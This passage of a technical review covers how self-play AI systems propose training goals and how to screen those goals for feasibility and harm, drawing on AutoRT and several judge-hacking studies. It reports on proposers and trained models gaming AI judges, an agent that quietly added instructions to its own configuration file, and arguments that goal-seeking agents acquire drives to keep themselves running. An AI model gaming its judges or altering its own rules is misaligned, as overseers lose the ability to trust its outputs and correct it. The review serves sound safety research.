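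A task must still pass a feasibility check to earn this reward. The solver has to succeed in some but not all of its attempts at the task. Among the tasks that pass, the proposer learns to write the more useful ones.

In Absolute Zero's loop, the new reward's average advantage of 2.7 points on mathematics is uncertain. Its coding advantage is more consistent, with higher accuracy on all three benchmarks and an average of 58.4%, compared with 56.9% for the difficulty reward.

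Part of this advantage may come from extra computation. Calculating the gradients lengthened each training step from 163 to 222 seconds, and a full run took 95 GPU-hours (hours of computing multiplied by the number of processors) instead of 71. When both methods had about 69 GPU-hours, the gap was 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. Nobody ran the difficulty reward for 95 GPU-hours, so we don't know whether it would have caught up.

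In theorem proving, the new reward combined with a reward for novelty reduced total computation, despite the extra computation the new reward required. The combination proved as many targets in 2,787 GPU-hours as the difficulty reward did in 4,652, or 40% less, although each method was run only once. Without the novelty reward, the proposer copied the reference theorem, which it could see in its prompt. In the coding experiments, the proposer couldn't copy the reference problems because it never saw them. Designers who use reference tasks as the standard should keep them out of the proposer's prompt or penalise copies.

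A more direct way to measure usefulness is to train a copy of the solver on some of the proposed tasks and test whether it improves. SOAR, another self-play method, does this, but it takes a lot of compute. In a version built for comparison with CompassPlay, each step needed 16 extra training runs but produced at most four different rewards for 256 tasks. After 109 GPU-hours, coding accuracy had fallen from 46.6% to 42.2%. This is weak evidence about how well SOAR can perform, since it was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, but the method itself requires the extra training.

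CompassPlay measures only whether practice is useful. Writing a program that deletes someone's files may train many of the same coding skills as writing one that sorts them, so a harmful task could earn a high reward. The calculation also requires a verified solution, which in theorem proving exists only after the solver has attempted the task, so it can't replace a check for harm before the attempt.

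### Screening a robot's tasks against written rules

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks tasks before robots attempt them. Google DeepMind used it for seven months in four office buildings, with more than 20 robots running at once, to collect about 77,000 attempts as training data. Each robot drives up to some objects, and a vision-language model describes the scene. A language model then proposes tasks, and a second language model call reviews each one, either assigning it to a suitable control method or rejecting it with a reason. The robot attempts one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random.

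Both the proposer and the reviewer receive a "robot constitution", a list of written rules. Some of these rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Safety rules discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Embodiment rules cover the robot's limits, such as how much it can lift and having only one arm. An optional line states what the user wants. In a test with 75 tasks per condition, instructions such as "collect gardening tasks" raised the share of relevant proposals from 28% to 61%, while the share of feasible ones fell from 83% to 77%.

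To test the review, Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and judged 31 of them unsafe or infeasible. The reviewer rejected 17 of those 31 tasks and 28 of the 228 acceptable ones, so the share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. The 14 unsafe or infeasible tasks it let through were all for human operators, who control the robot remotely, and the operators refused to carry them out.

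In a harder test, the researchers set up five scenes with things the robot shouldn't touch, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They varied the instructions for proposing tasks and then had a reviewer apply the constitution.

| Instructions for proposing tasks | Suitable before review | Suitable after review | Unsuitable tasks that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately unsafe | 13 of 49 | 13 of 15 | 2 of 36 |
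| No rules | 9 of 50 | 8 of 14 | 6 of 41 |
| Constitution | 35 of 50 | 25 of 30 | 5 of 15 |

Giving the proposer the rules mainly increased the number of suitable tasks that survived review, from 8 to 25. But the reviewer caught only two-thirds of the unsuitable tasks from this proposer, compared with 94% of those from the deliberately unsafe one. The samples are small, but it makes sense that a proposer with rules would mostly make mistakes that are harder to notice. The rules also mattered for the reviewer, since reviewing without the constitution left the share of suitable tasks about the same or slightly lower in all three conditions.

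In these tests, "suitable" means both safe and feasible. Approving a task that needs two arms counts as the same kind of error as approving one that involves a knife, so the figures don't show how many dangerous tasks got through. The reviewer was also a poor judge of feasibility. The simple scripted program that made most of the attempts succeeded only 21% of the time, and RT-2, an autonomous model, succeeded less than 5% of the time. An auditor should ask for separate records of the two kinds of rejection, because practice can make an infeasible task acceptable but can't do the same for a dangerous one.

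Ahn and colleagues say that prompting a model with rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them, and that people still need to supervise the robots. They added conventional robot safety controls as another layer.

Researchers have since built software that writes constitutions from real-world data and amends them to cover exceptions. On the ASIMOV benchmark, the best of these constitutions reached 84.3% agreement with human preferences, higher than constitutions written by people. But a model can still break a good rule if it misjudges the scene. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tested whether models could follow rules such as a 10-kilogram limit per arm when they had to judge from an image which objects complied. Every model broke the rules at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and visual evidence together.

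Developers now test safety and feasibility as separate abilities. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures whether a robot's planning model refuses unsafe commands, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the new planning model stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. Stopping near people protects them during a task, whatever the goal, so it complements a check on goals.

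### Penalising a bad task or keeping it out

Instead of using a veto, a designer could penalize the proposer heavily for bad tasks, hoping that it will stop writing them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice in *Survive or Collapse*, where the self-play task was to predict what Python programs print. They compared several rewards, with and without a gate that admitted a task to training only if its code ran and gave the same output twice.

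With the gate, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver's reward came only from agreement among its own answers. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested, including rewards based on the correct output. When the reward came from agreement, bad tasks could produce higher rewards than good ones, because the solver settled on the same answer more easily when a question was ambiguous.

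This result is evidence about desirability only by analogy, since the gate tested whether tasks were well formed. The result also depended on the setting. In a simpler programming language that can't produce ambiguous outputs, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. But the general reason for using a gate applies to harmful goals too. A penalty changes only what the proposer writes later, so the agent still trains on the penalized task.

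A gate that lets through a small share of failing tasks can also do damage before anyone notices. When Pu and colleagues admitted 5% of the tasks that failed the test, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems held up until the share admitted was much larger.

Penalties and vetoes can be combined, but a proposer that trains against a judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, as it does with a feasibility verifier. One option is to use one judge for the reward and a second, which the proposer never trains against, for the veto. Leaving vetoed goals out of the reward also removes the incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes, though the proposer may then keep submitting such goals.

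### Combining feasibility with desirability

Wherever a designer adds the desirability check, the system needs a rule for goals that do well on feasibility and badly on desirability, or the reverse. Suppose a household robot has two possible goals. Goal A is to tip the whole tub of fish food into the aquarium, which is easy but would probably kill the fish. Goal B is to fold the towels, which the robot manages half the time.

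| | Feasibility | Desirability | Weighted sum (0.7 and 0.3) | Product | Veto below 0.2 desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 0.95 | 0.05 | **0.68** | 0.0475 | Removed |
| Goal B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | **0.45** | Kept |

Under the weighted sum, the robot kills the fish. Raising B's desirability can't prevent this, because even a perfect score of 1 would only bring B's total to 0.65. A scores higher than B whenever feasibility has more than about 65% of the weight.

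A weighted sum has an advantage when the judge is noisy. If the judge wrongly gives the towels a desirability of 0, they still score 0.35 and the robot may eventually choose them, whereas a product would give them a score of 0. A sum is therefore reasonable for choosing between harmless goals. The setter-solver system also adds its losses, with $\beta$ weighting desirability, and its two test worlds contained nothing that could get hurt.

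Multiplying feasibility by desirability requires no choice of weights, and a goal needs a decent score on both to do well. If desirability measures the benefit of achieving a goal, and failure does no harm, the product is the expected benefit of trying. Self-Guided Self-Play uses a similar product, with a difficulty score in place of feasibility.

But a product can let harmful goals through in several ways:

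- Like any ranking, it lets the robot pursue A when there is no better candidate. Even with B available, a robot that picks goals in proportion to their scores chooses A nearly one time in ten.
- Rescaling can hide a low score. Bailey and colleagues stretch the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1. This is harmless for theorems, but in a batch of entirely harmful goals the least bad one would get the full reward.
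- Practice raises the score. A goal with a desirability of 0.3 scores 0.03 when the robot succeeds 10% of the time and 0.285 when it succeeds 95% of the time, although nobody wants the result any more than before.
- A single desirability score can average out a danger. Putting the carving knife in the children's cutlery drawer clears the worktop, so a judge might rate it 0.95 for usefulness and 0.05 for harmlessness, which average 0.5. With a feasibility of 0.95, the product is 0.475, and the knife beats the towels.

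The veto on overall desirability wouldn't stop the knife either, since a score of 0.5 is well above the cut-off. A veto on harmlessness alone would stop it, which is a good reason to have the judge score usefulness and harmlessness separately, even though both are part of desirability.

A veto's main strength is that feasibility can't compensate for a bad score, so A stays off the list however skilled the robot becomes at tipping out fish food. Each rejection also leaves a record that a person can inspect. But the designer has to choose a cut-off and accept that the veto will block some good goals. AutoRT's reviewer, for example, rejected 12% of the acceptable tasks. A veto also works only if the judge detects the harm.

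Replacing feasibility with a learnability score can make a bad rule look safe. Under the $4r(1-r)$ measure, A scores only 0.19 because the robot has almost mastered it, while B scores 1, so the weighted sum favours B by 0.97 to 0.15. But a harmful goal that the robot achieves half the time would also score 1 for learnability, and its total would be about 0.72 even with a desirability of 0.05.

An agent that can affect people should veto harmful goals before attempting any, then rank the rest by usefulness multiplied by feasibility or learnability. The ranking can tolerate some noise, because a mistake there mostly wastes time. The designer also has to decide what happens when the veto removes every candidate. ULEE's fallback, a random pick from all of them, would make vetoed goals such as the fish food one eligible again. The robot should instead ask for new proposals a limited number of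 times, then ask a person or do nothing.

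## Testing the desirability check

A desirability check is usually a trained or prompted model, so selecting goals by its scores, or training a proposer on them, causes the same kinds of error as it does with a feasibility verifier. But its mistakes are harder to discover, because the agent's own attempts at a goal don't reveal them.

### How the two checks get corrected

If a feasibility verifier wrongly accepts a goal, the agent tries it and fails, and the failure becomes training data. A desirability check's mistakes may not produce a failure to learn from, because the agent may well achieve the undesirable goal. For example, when a household robot throws an unpaid bill in the recycling, the log records a success. The owner may find out a month later from a payment reminder, and may never connect the missing bill with the robot.

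| Mistake | What the agent's attempts reveal |
|---|---|
| Feasibility verifier accepts an impossible goal | Repeated failure |
| Feasibility verifier rejects an achievable goal | Nothing, unless the agent retries it and succeeds |
| Desirability check accepts a harmful goal | Nothing; the log may show a success |
| Desirability check rejects a harmless goal | Nothing, even if the agent tries it |

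People can often judge a goal from its description, so they can test the desirability check by reviewing a sample of rejected goals without the agent attempting any of them. Retrying rejected goals, the usual way to find those a feasibility verifier wrongly rejected, doesn't work here because success at a goal doesn't show that people wanted it, and the attempt may do the harm that the check was meant to prevent.

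Breakages and complaints reveal some harm. But a designer who retrained the check only on complaints would teach it to recognize only the harms that people notice and trace back to the robot, so the labels have to come from people who actively look for mistakes.

### Error rates on harmful and harmless goals

In the earlier household example, a perfect feasibility filter accepted 400 goals, of which 30 (7.5%) were harmful. Suppose a desirability check now catches 90% of the harmful goals and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. On average it passes 3 harmful goals and 351.5 harmless ones, so the harmful share falls to

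$$\frac{3}{3+351.5}\approx 0.8\%.$$

Overall accuracy understates this improvement. The check judges 94.6% of the 400 goals correctly, but a check that accepted everything would judge 92.5% correctly while letting through ten times as many harmful goals. An auditor should ask separately for the rate of harmful goals accepted and the rate of harmless goals rejected, because the two errors have different effects. If the check wrongly rejected 20% of harmless goals instead of 5%, the harmful share of accepted goals would rise only slightly, to 1.0%, but the robot would lose about 55 more harmless goals. If it caught 99% of harmful goals instead of 90%, the harmful share would fall to less than 0.1%.

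The catch rate, the share of harmful goals that the check rejects, is hard to measure because harmful goals are rare. The reviewer in AutoRT rejected 17 of 31 unsafe or infeasible tasks (55%), but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be from 38% to 71%. Measuring a 90% catch rate to within five percentage points requires about 140 harmful goals. If 5% of proposals are harmful, people would have to label roughly 2,800 proposals to find that many.

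Writing harmful goals by hand is quicker, but it can make the check look better than it is. AutoRT's reviewer caught a much larger share of the unsuitable tasks when the proposer was told to be unsafe than when it was told to follow the rules. A test set should therefore include harmful goals that the real generator produced by accident, even if there are only a few.

### How many accepted goals to audit

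A designer can also estimate the harmful share directly by having people label a random sample of the goals that passed the check. Suppose they label 300 and find no harmful ones. If the true harmful share is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is about 5% when $p$ is 1%, so the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 1%. If a sample of $n$ goals contains no harmful ones, the bound is roughly $3/n$.

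| Goals audited, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful share | Harmful goals this allows at 100 goals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 1 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every ten days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every hundred days |

The household check, with its harmful share of 0.8%, would produce a clean sample of 300 about 8% of the time. One harmful goal in the sample would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Labellers also miss some harmful goals. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample of 300 supports a bound of 1.25%.

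Random samples of any practical size are too small to test for rare but severe harms, such as starting a fire. A designer can instead search specifically for goals that involve heat, blades, medicines or locked doors, and write rules against them. The bound also applies only to goals like those in the sample, and both the proposer and the agent keep changing.

### When the proposer trains against the check

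In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how much a judge's error rate can change once another model trains on its verdicts. Small language models solved school mathematics problems and got a reward when a judge model accepted their solutions. The judge, whose weights stayed fixed, saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. At the start, Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows results for a solver with 0.5 billion parameters.

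| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Solver's accuracy, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The judge didn't necessarily cause the flat accuracy in the last row, because rewarding this solver for correct answers didn't detectably improve its accuracy either. The sharp rise in accepted wrong answers matters more for an audit. More accurate judges did better, but even the best judge in the table became about three times as likely to accept a wrong answer. If the household check's miss rate tripled from 10% to 30%, it would pass 9 harmful goals instead of 3, and the harmful share would rise from 0.8% to 2.5%. This assumes the proposer submits the same mix of goals, but training would also make the goals that the check wrongly passes more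 common.

A judge's score on a fixed test set may not even predict which judge will hold up better when a model is trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to reproduce a stronger model's scores. Judges that reasoned before scoring did only slightly better on the test set than those that didn't. But models trained against the non-reasoning judges soon got worse scores from the stronger model, while those trained against the reasoning judges got very good scores because they had learned to write answers that fooled the stronger model too. A second AI judge can therefore miss the problem even when it is kept out of training.

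*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by using keywords to which the judge was sensitive. The paper points out that this looked the same on the scoreboard as a real improvement. Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. When people tuned a judge on ten cases, it came to fit those cases instead of human judgement in general.

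The test for a desirability check is to let the proposer train against it in a sandbox for at least as long as in the planned run. People then label a fresh sample of the accepted goals by whether they approve of them. If the check's average score has risen but the share of approved goals hasn't, the proposer is exploiting the check.

One possible defence is to add a critic that argues against the proposer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a weaker judge. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. They then had the same model also act as a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Staying near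 the peak may matter more than the two extra points, because without correct answers nobody could have known when to stop the judge-only run.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it won almost every exchange by writing at length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its word count. A critic that argues against each proposed goal might similarly help a desirability check, but these experiments covered only mathematics, where the judge can at least try to verify an objection.

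### Why early approval doesn't cover later goals

Even if nobody trains the proposer against the check, an open-ended system will produce goals unlike those on which people tested it. Hughes and colleagues define such systems in terms of an observer who tries to predict what comes next. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the system's $T$-th product after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

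$$\text{novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb E[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)],$$

$$\text{learnable:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb E[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)].$$

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning at time $t$ will always find something harder to predict further ahead. Learnability means that watching for longer makes any later product easier to predict. A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because the observer soon learns the pattern of the noise and nothing new follows. A household robot might be open-ended if someone who had watched it for a week could predict tomorrow's goals fairly well but not next year's, and if watching for another month would improve their predictions.

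Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this definition to argue that safety approval expires. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that a product $A$ would do, and $M_t$ the observer's knowledge at time $t$. The estimated risk of a later product is $R_t(A)=\mathbb E[h(A)\mid M_t]$, and it is acceptable if it is no more than some limit $\epsilon$. Approval fails to carry over if, for some times $t<u<v$, the product made at time $u$ is within the limit but the one made at time $v$ exceeds it:

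$$R_t(A_u)\le\epsilon<R_t(A_v).$$

Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of injury per goal. In its first week the robot moves cups, at a risk of 0.1%, and people approve the robot. Two months later it has learned to use the kettle and proposes carrying boiling water to the table, at a risk of 5%. The approval was based on moving cups, so it isn't evidence that the robot's goals with the kettle will stay within the limit.

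The formula shows how approval could fail, but doesn't prove that it will. Novelty makes later goals harder to predict, but not necessarily more harmful. A system that only designs obstacle courses in a simulator might run forever without exceeding the limit. The argument is stronger for a robot in a home, where each new skill makes more harmful goals feasible.

Both risk estimates in the formula also use what the observer knows at time $t$. The formula therefore covers cases where the existing check would flag the later goal, and running the check on every new goal is enough to catch those. Goals so unfamiliar that the check wrongly gives them a low risk are harder to catch and require new labels from people.

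A designer should measure separately how often the check agrees with people on the newest goals. Suppose the check agrees with people on 96.5% of older goals but only 70% of this week's, and this week's make up 2% of the log. Overall agreement is still 96.0%, so the total barely shows the drop. The auditor also needs to know the share of harmful goals that the check rejects, because a check that approves everything will agree with people most of the time.

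Updating the check is harder than measuring its decline. Bailey and colleagues kept their guide frozen and say this is probably not enough for the hardest theorems, because what makes a good stepping stone changes as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to favour stepping stones that were soon followed by a proof of the target. Those proofs would provide labels for usefulness that don't depend on the guide's own output, but there is no equivalent of a finished proof for labelling harm.

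*J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that retrains its judge alongside the proposer and solver, and warns that training a judge on preferences it has labelled itself may reinforce its biases. The system instead bases the labels on how it produced each answer. For example, an answer produced by breaking a hard task into easier parts is labelled as better than one the solver gave in a single attempt. This may work for judging the quality of answers, but a check for harm needs labels from people, because a more elaborate version of a harmful goal is still harmful.

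People can't label everything, so Sheth and colleagues suggest some ways to ration their attention. A cheap monitor can screen every product and pass doubtful ones to a more capable model or a person. Limiting how much successive products may differ would also let reviewers keep up with the generator. The rules themselves need protection from change. They cite a report that an agent built with OpenClaw, software that lets language models act on a user's computer, had scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file. The agent's owner noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later.

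### When the same model proposes and judges

Many systems use the same language model, with different instructions, to propose goals and to judge them. If the model doesn't know that a certain cleaning product gives off toxic fumes when mixed with bleach, it may propose mixing them and then approve the proposal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives some evidence that a model is worse at recognizing better answers when it couldn't have produced them itself. A model picked the better of two answers 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have improved a poor answer unaided, but only 72.2% where the improvement had needed a user's feedback.

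Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate weaker models, especially those from their own provider or family, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges' errors are about as correlated across providers as within one. Designers should measure how much the models' errors overlap instead of assuming that another company's model is independent.

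Adding more judges runs into the same difficulty. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, their votes are worth about as much as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx2.2$. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

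Suppose the household robot has a second check that also misses 10% of harmful goals. If its errors are independent of the first check's, an average of 0.3 of the 30 harmful goals will pass both. If it instead misses 60% of the harmful goals that the first check missed, 1.8 will pass both. The second check's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases, so the useful figure is its miss rate on harmful goals that the first check accepted.

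In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model answered school mathematics questions without being allowed to reason at length, judged its own answers, and was trained to produce more of the kind it accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to approve. When Zhou rewarded the model for correct answers instead, acceptance didn't diverge from accuracy. The effect was also much smaller when the model could reason and got most answers right, since the judge had fewer errors to accept.

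Zhou discovered the inflated scores by comparing the answers with a key that neither the model nor the judge had seen. A designer can test a desirability check in the same way, using a set of goals that people have labelled and keeping it out of all prompts and training data. The set should include harms that other models have missed, for example from incident reports.

A judge instructed to check the calculation accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it worked out its own answer before assessing the proposed one. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems and compare two numbers. "What should the robot do next?" has no single right answer to compare with. A designer could have the judge list what must not happen in a particular room before it sees the proposed goal, and Zhou mentions committing to such criteria in advance as future work. The list wouldn't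 help with dangers outside the model's knowledge.

### Would the check remove useful stepping stones?

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that ambitious discoveries often depend on earlier steps that don't resemble them, so a search that keeps only what looks useful will miss them. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives two examples. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. In AI research, the potential of deep neural networks was unclear for many years.

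Even a small rate of wrong rejections could block a skill that depends on several goals. Suppose the robot must practise ten particular goals to learn a valuable skill, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of harmless goals, independently of each other. The chance that all ten pass is $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$. If a second set of ten goals leads to the same skill, the chance that at least one set passes in full rises to 84%. If the check also rejected half of all harmless goals because they had no obvious use, any given set would pass in full only about once in a thousand cases.

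This is another reason to veto only harmful goals and use predicted usefulness only to rank the rest, so that the agent still gets some practice at goals that seem useless. It is a weaker reason to drop the veto entirely. A robot may learn something from mixing bleach with other cleaning products, but a designer who thinks the skill is important can let the robot practice it safely in a simulator.

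Ecoffet and colleagues don't conclude that designers should leave open-ended systems alone. They compare two imaginary societies that both want to develop a certain technology. One allows all research and shares every finding, which also spreads better ways of making weapons. The other has an agency that controls what scientists study and share, and it makes much less progress. Ecoffet and colleagues consider it unclear how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk. Breeders have shown that people can steer an open-ended process, for example by producing tame foxes in 30 generations. But the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve.

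Some evidence also suggests that guidance can help a search. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which human choices made a search for novelty more efficient. To address the worry about creativity, Sheth and colleagues propose that limits depend on the stakes, with more freedom in art and games and less in robotics or medicine. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety always trade off against each other, but they argue this in general terms and don't measure it.

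A designer can measure how much a particular check limits what an agent learns. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simulated benchmark in which a search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that involves crashing into a wall. Running the same goal generator in such a simulator with and without the check would show how many harmful attempts the check prevents and how many useful skills it keeps the agent from learning.

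### The case against giving agents goals

A more radical response is to avoid building general-purpose agents that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody knows how to specify a goal without loopholes, and that an agent may learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour in every test. It also argues that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to keep itself running and gain more control. A check on individual goals might miss this, because a goal such as "make sure the charger stays plugged in" looks harmless.

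Scientist AI, a proposed alternative to AI agents, would build theories to explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing anything in the world. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. The same system could in principle assess proposed goals. Because it would express its uncertainty, it might send unfamiliar goals to a person instead of approving them with misplaced confidence. But people would still have to define harm and decide how much risk to accept.

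A robot can't learn to fold towels just by answering questions about them. Bengio and colleagues accept that designers can make an agent less dangerous by limiting what it knows, what it can do and how far ahead it plans, so a robot that only practises folding towels isn't their main concern. The disagreement matters more for scientific discovery. Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI, while Bengio and colleagues argue that a system without goals could design good experiments. The two views are partly compatible, since the formal definition of open-endedness requires a stream of novel and learnable products but not an agent.

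Scientist AI is a research plan, so its advantages over a conventional judge are unproven. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, acting on the answers and reporting back the results. They therefore also want technical, security and legal safeguards on its use.
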